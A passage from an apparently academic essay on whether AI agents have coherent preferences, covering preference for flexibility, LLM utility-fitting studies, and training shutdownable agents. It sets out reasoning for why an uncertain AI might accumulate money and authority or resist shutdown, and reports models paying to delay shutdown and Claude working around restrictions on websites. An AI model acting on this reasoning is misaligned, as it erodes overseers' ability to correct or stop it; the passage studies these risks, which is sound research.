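The last objection is the most damaging, and it also applies to Tarsney's random agents, because no developer draws a utility function at random. But it doesn't affect the argument from training, which is about the values that training tends to produce. Thorstad also sets a demanding standard by asking whether a wide range of agents would be likely to seek catastrophic power. As Tarsney notes, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

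### Paying to keep options open

Tarsney's agent knows the whole decision tree, but an AI in a large world doesn't, which may make power more attractive to it. Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) studies agents that choose a set of options now and one item from the set later. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, illustrates this choice with a diner who has to pick a menu months in advance. If she knows she will want steak, a menu of steak and fish is worth no more to her than steak alone. So if she strictly prefers the longer menu to either dish alone, she must be unsure what she will want.

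Kreps proved that under mild conditions such an agent acts as if it valued a menu at

V(menu) = Σₛ max U(item, s), taking the best item on the menu in each state s.

Each state s is a way the agent's preferences might turn out. Kreps derives these states from how the agent ranks menus instead of taking them as given. *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (Kreps, 1992) therefore reinterprets the model as one of unforeseen events. An agent may have no idea what could happen and still have a view about how good its options might turn out to be.

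Suppose the house-planning AI has to decide whether to commit to timber now or keep the freedom to use brick or steel. It has met an unforeseen problem in about one house in five. It can't describe the next one, but it thinks the problem is as likely to favor brick as steel:

| | No surprise (0.8) | Surprise that favors brick (0.1) | Surprise that favors steel (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber | 10 | 0 | 0 |
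| Brick | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Steel | 5 | 0 | 10 |

With the probabilities written out, the menus are worth

V(timber) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 8

V(timber, brick) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

V(timber, brick, steel) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10.

The AI should give up at most 2 units to keep all three options. If surprises were twice as common, timber alone would be worth 6 and the full menu still 10, so it should give up at most 4. An AI that was certain there would be no surprises would give up nothing, because it would expect to use timber whatever else was on the menu.

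Resources help keep options open. A deposit commits the AI to timber, whereas unspent money can buy any of the three. The authority to change plans without asking anyone has a similar effect, and so does remaining switched on. Expecting surprises therefore gives an AI a reason to want money, authority and survival that a more complacent AI with the same goal lacks. It also shifts the AI's preference away from specialized tools for a known plan and towards resources that would serve almost any plan.

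Incomplete preferences may strengthen this pull. Kraus and Sagi (2002), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, model an agent that can only partly rank its future options, so its later choices are partly undetermined. They show that if those choices must be consistent with what the agent was willing to give up earlier, the agent values flexibility. If the AI can't rank brick against steel, it has a reason to keep both available until it must choose. So gaps in an agent's preferences make it less willing to gamble for power but more interested in keeping its options open.

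Kreps's theorem is limited as a forecasting tool because an agent that likes longer menus, whatever is on them, also satisfies its conditions. Dekel and colleagues show that quite different sets of states can represent such an agent's preferences. They make the set of states essentially unique by letting menus include lotteries. Without evidence as rich as an AI's preferences over such menus, someone who watches it save money can't tell which surprises it is preparing for, or whether it just likes having money.

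### When surprises favor caution

The formula for menus assumes that flexibility never hurts. Dekel and colleagues drop this assumption, because an agent may want to commit itself for strategic reasons, to avoid temptation, or because a long menu is hard to think through. Gallow adds that having more options than others can cause resentment. An AI that builds up reserves to keep its options open will end up with fewer options if the reserves alarm its owners and they respond by restricting it.

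The formula also assumes that the agent learns which state it is in before it chooses. Suppose the house-planning AI has kept all three materials available but won't notice a problem unless the owner points it out. Without the owner, it has to use the same material in every state. Its best choice is timber, worth 8, and keeping the other materials available adds nothing. With the owner's warning, it can choose correctly each time and get 10. This gives an AI that knows it overlooks things a reason to keep people informed and listen to them, and a strong reason not to get rid of them.

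Ambitious plans are also the most exposed to surprises. If each step of a plan has a 5 percent chance of meeting an unforeseen problem that ruins it, and the problems are independent, a three-step plan succeeds about 86 percent of the time and a fifty-step plan about 8 percent. If failure is worth nothing, the long plan has to be worth about eleven times as much as the short one to be the better bet. A failed attempt to take over would probably be worse than nothing, since people would then shut the AI down. Gallow's bias against leaving things to chance also favors shorter plans. But an AI with general resources can recover from many surprises, so this calculation counts much less against slowly accumulating money and influence than against plans that need every step to work.

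Surprises can also shorten an agent's planning horizon. The house-planning AI may have a good idea of what a new roof will do this winter but little idea of how it will affect the neighborhood in fifty years. Under DiGiovanni's method, the range of expected values for distant effects may be so wide that no option is better than another. If the AI then decides by near effects alone, it has little reason to seek power that takes decades to become useful. But the method doesn't require the AI to set distant effects aside, and an AI that cares a lot about the far future could see its ignorance as a reason to gather resources until it knows more.

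When an agent has no preference between two options, its choice depends on its default. Under Bewley's rule, it keeps what it has unless it prefers an alternative, so it would pass up a risky bid for power if it had no preference between making the bid and keeping what it has. Developers could instead try to train an AI to ask a person in such cases. An AI that picks arbitrarily is more worrying, because if it gets enough opportunities to seize power, it will eventually take one.

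These considerations make an AI that knows it may be missing something less likely to attempt a sudden, irreversible takeover. They do much less to stop it from quietly building up reserves or resisting shutdown, which it may see as caution. The reason to defer to people lasts only while they notice things the AI misses, and even then the AI could value their warnings without letting them make the decisions.

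## What present AI systems show about coherence

Researchers have started to test whether the choices of real AI systems fit a utility function. In most of these studies, researchers ask a language model which of two outcomes it would prefer.

### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They had 23 language models choose between pairs of these outcomes by answering "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, so the answers gave a probability that the model picks one outcome over the other.

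They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and an amount of random variation σ(x):

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)].

Φ converts a difference measured in standard deviations into a probability. If x is one standard deviation better than y, the language model should pick x about 84 percent of the time. If the fitted utilities also predict choices the researchers left out of the fit, a single utility function describes the language model well.

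The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. Larger models also assigned lotteries values closer to the lotteries' expected utility, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

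Later studies found similar consistency in newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices in four areas, including countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 percent of held-out choices. The seven models include GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 but none of the strongest current systems. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to a perfect 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models.

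This is the trend that Bales's weaker premise predicts, but the studies don't show that pressure to avoid losses caused it. Larger models may understand the outcomes better. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models get larger, and suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. A model could learn from human writing that a child's life matters more than a kayak without having lost anything through inconsistency.

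### What a forced choice hides

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't report that it has no preference. For certain pairs, some models always gave the same letter, whichever outcome that letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns such answers into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices better. This is good evidence that the models favored neither outcome, but an even split is consistent with either indifference or a preferential gap.

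Improving one option slightly could distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. Suppose a model splits evenly between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, and picks the egg plus a dollar over the plain egg 95 percent of the time. If every option has the same amount of random variation, the Thurstonian model implies that the egg plus a dollar will also beat the album 95 percent of the time. A model with a preferential gap would still split about evenly between them. Mazeika and colleagues instead use the confidence of a model's choices as a proxy for completeness, which doesn't test for this difference.

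In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy. Between 48.2 and 100 percent of each model's answers were neutral. Rankings based on the remaining decisive answers matched the models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas better than rankings based on forced answers did. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made too few decisive choices to support a ranking.

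Forcing a model to choose therefore creates some of the completeness that the test seems to measure. But an answer of "depends" doesn't show that the model's preferences are incomplete. An agent that can rank every fully described situation could still say that the choice between truthfulness and privacy depends on the details, and developers may have trained some models to avoid taking sides.

Models can also make the opposite mistake when reasoning about someone else's preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a set of preferences that sometimes left a comparison open. On one task, two models almost never recognized that the answer was undetermined, although they got every matching comparison right when the preferences settled it. An AI that acts for a person with preferential gaps might therefore fill them in without asking.

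### One model, several rankings

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities changed little when they translated the questions, added typing errors or inserted unrelated computer code. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. They had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between outcomes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all.

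The overall order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But on average across the models, 60.8 percent of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least two contexts. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region are worth one in another, also varied by context. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

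Some of the largest swings in exchange rates may come from the method, because the rates are ratios of utilities measured from "no change" and can jump when one of the utilities is close to zero. Trhlik and colleagues also can't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its prediction of what the user wanted. A model that writes a script for a video blogger may be predicting what the blogger would say.

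We could restore coherence by treating the task as part of the outcome, just as we could explain the apple, banana and carrot trades by letting utilities depend on the time. But utilities fitted to essays and news articles would then imply nothing about a new task, such as running a company.

Similar problems arise when a model estimates what a user would pay for things. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that a model's judgments are not consistent with each item having a single dollar value and an offer being worth that value minus the item's price. These judgments are about a user's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about any preferences the model may have.

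Random variation around one ranking can't explain all the inconsistencies. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. If a model has one ranking plus independent noise, and usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more than noise could explain. One of them chose to sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive and an executive rather than an old woman, but an old woman rather than an athlete.

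Chawla and colleagues often predicted a model's answers better by assuming that it has several consistent rankings and draws one at random for each answer. With three equally likely rankings, like those of the members of the company board that decides by majority vote, a model could pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

Such a model might be open to a money pump. Suppose it starts with A and can pay a cent to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. If it draws a new ranking for each offer and pays whenever it prefers the new option, the chance that it completes the cycle is (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. If it keeps one ranking for the whole conversation, it will never complete the cycle. The study collected separate answers, so it doesn't show whether a model would keep one ranking or draw new ones during a long task.

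The rankings need not represent competing values, because patchy knowledge could produce the same pattern. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of almost five rankings for city populations, which have only one correct order, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one for both populations and the runaway car. The low rate of cycles in Mazeika and colleagues' study may partly reflect their outcomes, which include trivial gifts and global disasters. Models seem most consistent when options differ greatly in importance, and less so when options are close or hard to compare.

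### Preferences that don't motivate

Even a perfect fit would not show whether the preferences affect anything besides the answers. Zhou and Ackerman told models that they were in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Three other models then judged pairs of entries without being told which outcome was tied to each entry.

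The entries that models wrote for their preferred outcomes won 51.2 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Models pursuing those outcomes should have written better entries for them. They were able to write better ones, since entries written after an instruction to try hard won 76.8 percent of the time. The consequences of winning did have some effect. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no sponsor.

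These models ranked outcomes but didn't work harder to bring about the ones they ranked highest, so their rankings alone are not evidence that they are goal-directed. But the experiment covers only the quality of short pieces of writing. A model might have doubted that the sponsor existed, or might pursue an outcome it could bring about directly.

Persistence can also appear without any evidence of a coherent ranking. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. An earlier Anthropic review of cybersecurity incidents found that the models kept pursuing their assigned exercises, except that some tried to end the task. The goal of finishing an exercise is enough to explain this persistence, and an agent can have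 that goal without being able to compare all its other options.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. His evidence was a survey in which one group ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organizations by intelligence, and other people ranked them by coherence. The entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent.

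Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, tested the idea on models' mistakes. They split the error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence is measured here as variance divided by total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose mistakes average out scores 1.

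In one study, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the extra time that hard questions take doesn't fully explain the pattern.

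Larger Qwen3 models made mistakes that were more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function. As these networks grew, variance came to dominate their error. Combining several attempts reduced incoherence.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, they measure incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, and a larger one has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 6, incoherence rises from 25 to 60 percent.

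This kind of incoherence is also different from the kind that money pumps exploit. An agent with cyclic preferences might make the same choices on every attempt, and so have no variance, while an agent with coherent preferences might vary a lot because it calculates badly. The results bear more directly on goal-directedness, which requires reliability, and they give some reason to doubt that longer reasoning alone will make a model reliable. But the models date from 2025, and the main tests had known right answers, unlike a task such as planning a company's strategy for the next twenty years.

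### Training a gap

Developers could also try to give an AI preferential gaps on purpose. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* so that agents would not resist shutdown. Their agents are meant to have preferences between courses of events that last equally long, but none between courses of different lengths, and so no preference for running longer as such. The researchers count an agent as lacking a preference if it chooses at random.

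They trained simple agents in gridworlds, which are small grids of squares that an agent moves around. The grids contain coins of different values and a button that delays shutdown. Each agent goes through the same grid many times without being able to tell one run from another. The reward for a coin worth c is

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current run, and k is the number of possible lengths. N is how many earlier runs had the same length as this one, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of this length.

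For example, suppose λ is 0.81, there are two possible lengths, and the first run was long. The agent's reward for the second run is multiplied by 0.9 if that run is also long and by about 1.11 if it is short. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't do that because it doesn't know what it did before. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy chooses each length half the time and collects as much as it can in either case. Their agents learned to come close to such a policy with little extra training.

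Dividing by m matters for whether the agent has a preferential gap or is indifferent. If we add more coins to the long run, m rises too, so the best long run still earns the same reward and the agent should still choose evenly between long and short runs. An indifferent agent would instead start to prefer the long run. However, these agents learned a table specific to the grid they trained in, so the experiment shows that training can produce the right choices but not that agents will carry them over to new situations.

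In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. They tested the language models in an unfamiliar setting where the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training lowered the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. For each model, the share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from more than half to almost none.

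So the training carried over in part. But Thornley and colleagues' theory requires an agent that never gives anything up to change how long it runs, and a 30 percent chance of doing so is far too high. The findings also don't show whether the gaps would survive later training that rewards only outcomes.

There is a reason to fear that they wouldn't. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that agents sometimes should run for longer.

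Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. If it chooses each run half the time, it collects 50.5 coins on average, while an agent that always delays shutdown collects 100. The first agent loses nothing by its own standards, because it has no preference between runs of different lengths. But its developers lose almost half the coins, so they have an incentive to train it to delay shutdown unless they value easy shutdown more than the extra coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss.

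### A test with something new in it

All these studies use outcomes that the researchers chose in advance, so they measure coherence in small worlds. A test for large worlds would have to introduce a possibility that the model hadn't considered. Suppose a language model plans houses in a simulated town, where the researchers have invented a local stone that crumbles near a certain paint. The test could go as follows:

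1. The researchers measure the model's credences and utilities for the outcomes it knows about. They also ask it to list everything that could go wrong, to check that crumbling stone isn't on the list.
2. Partway through the project, a letter from a neighbor describes a wall that crumbled after someone painted it.
3. The researchers repeat the original questions and add new ones about crumbling walls.

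Researchers could then check whether the model's old credences keep their ratios, as reverse Bayesianism requires, and whether it still ranks the old outcomes in the same order. They could also sell the model a ticket like the one on the timber delivery before the letter arrives, then offer to buy it back afterward. They could check the model's earlier plans to see whether it had kept money in reserve for surprises.

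Running many copies of the model would test how well its original utilities predict the ones it has after a discovery. If fifty copies agree closely about the original outcomes but disagree widely about crumbling walls, the original utilities are not much help in predicting what the model will do after a discovery. If the copies agree about both, something other than the axioms, such as shared training, must be guiding how they respond.

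Two existing tests come fairly close to testing unawareness. Mazeika and colleagues' question about the painting requires the model to think of the options itself, although the researchers compare its answer with their own list. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tests the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that a model's relative preference between two options stay the same when another option is added. The models as a group did worst on this test. The worst violations came from models with a strong bias toward certain positions or labels, so they may be weak evidence about values. In both tests, the model could also have already known about the options.

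The crumbling-wall test would need comparison groups for the same reason. One group of copies would learn about the stone at the start, and another would hear that crumbling is possible but very unlikely, which would help separate unawareness from low credence. A third would get an equally long letter about something irrelevant. Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the task can reorder a model's preferences, so without the third group the researchers couldn't tell whether a change came from learning about the new possibility or just from reading a letter.
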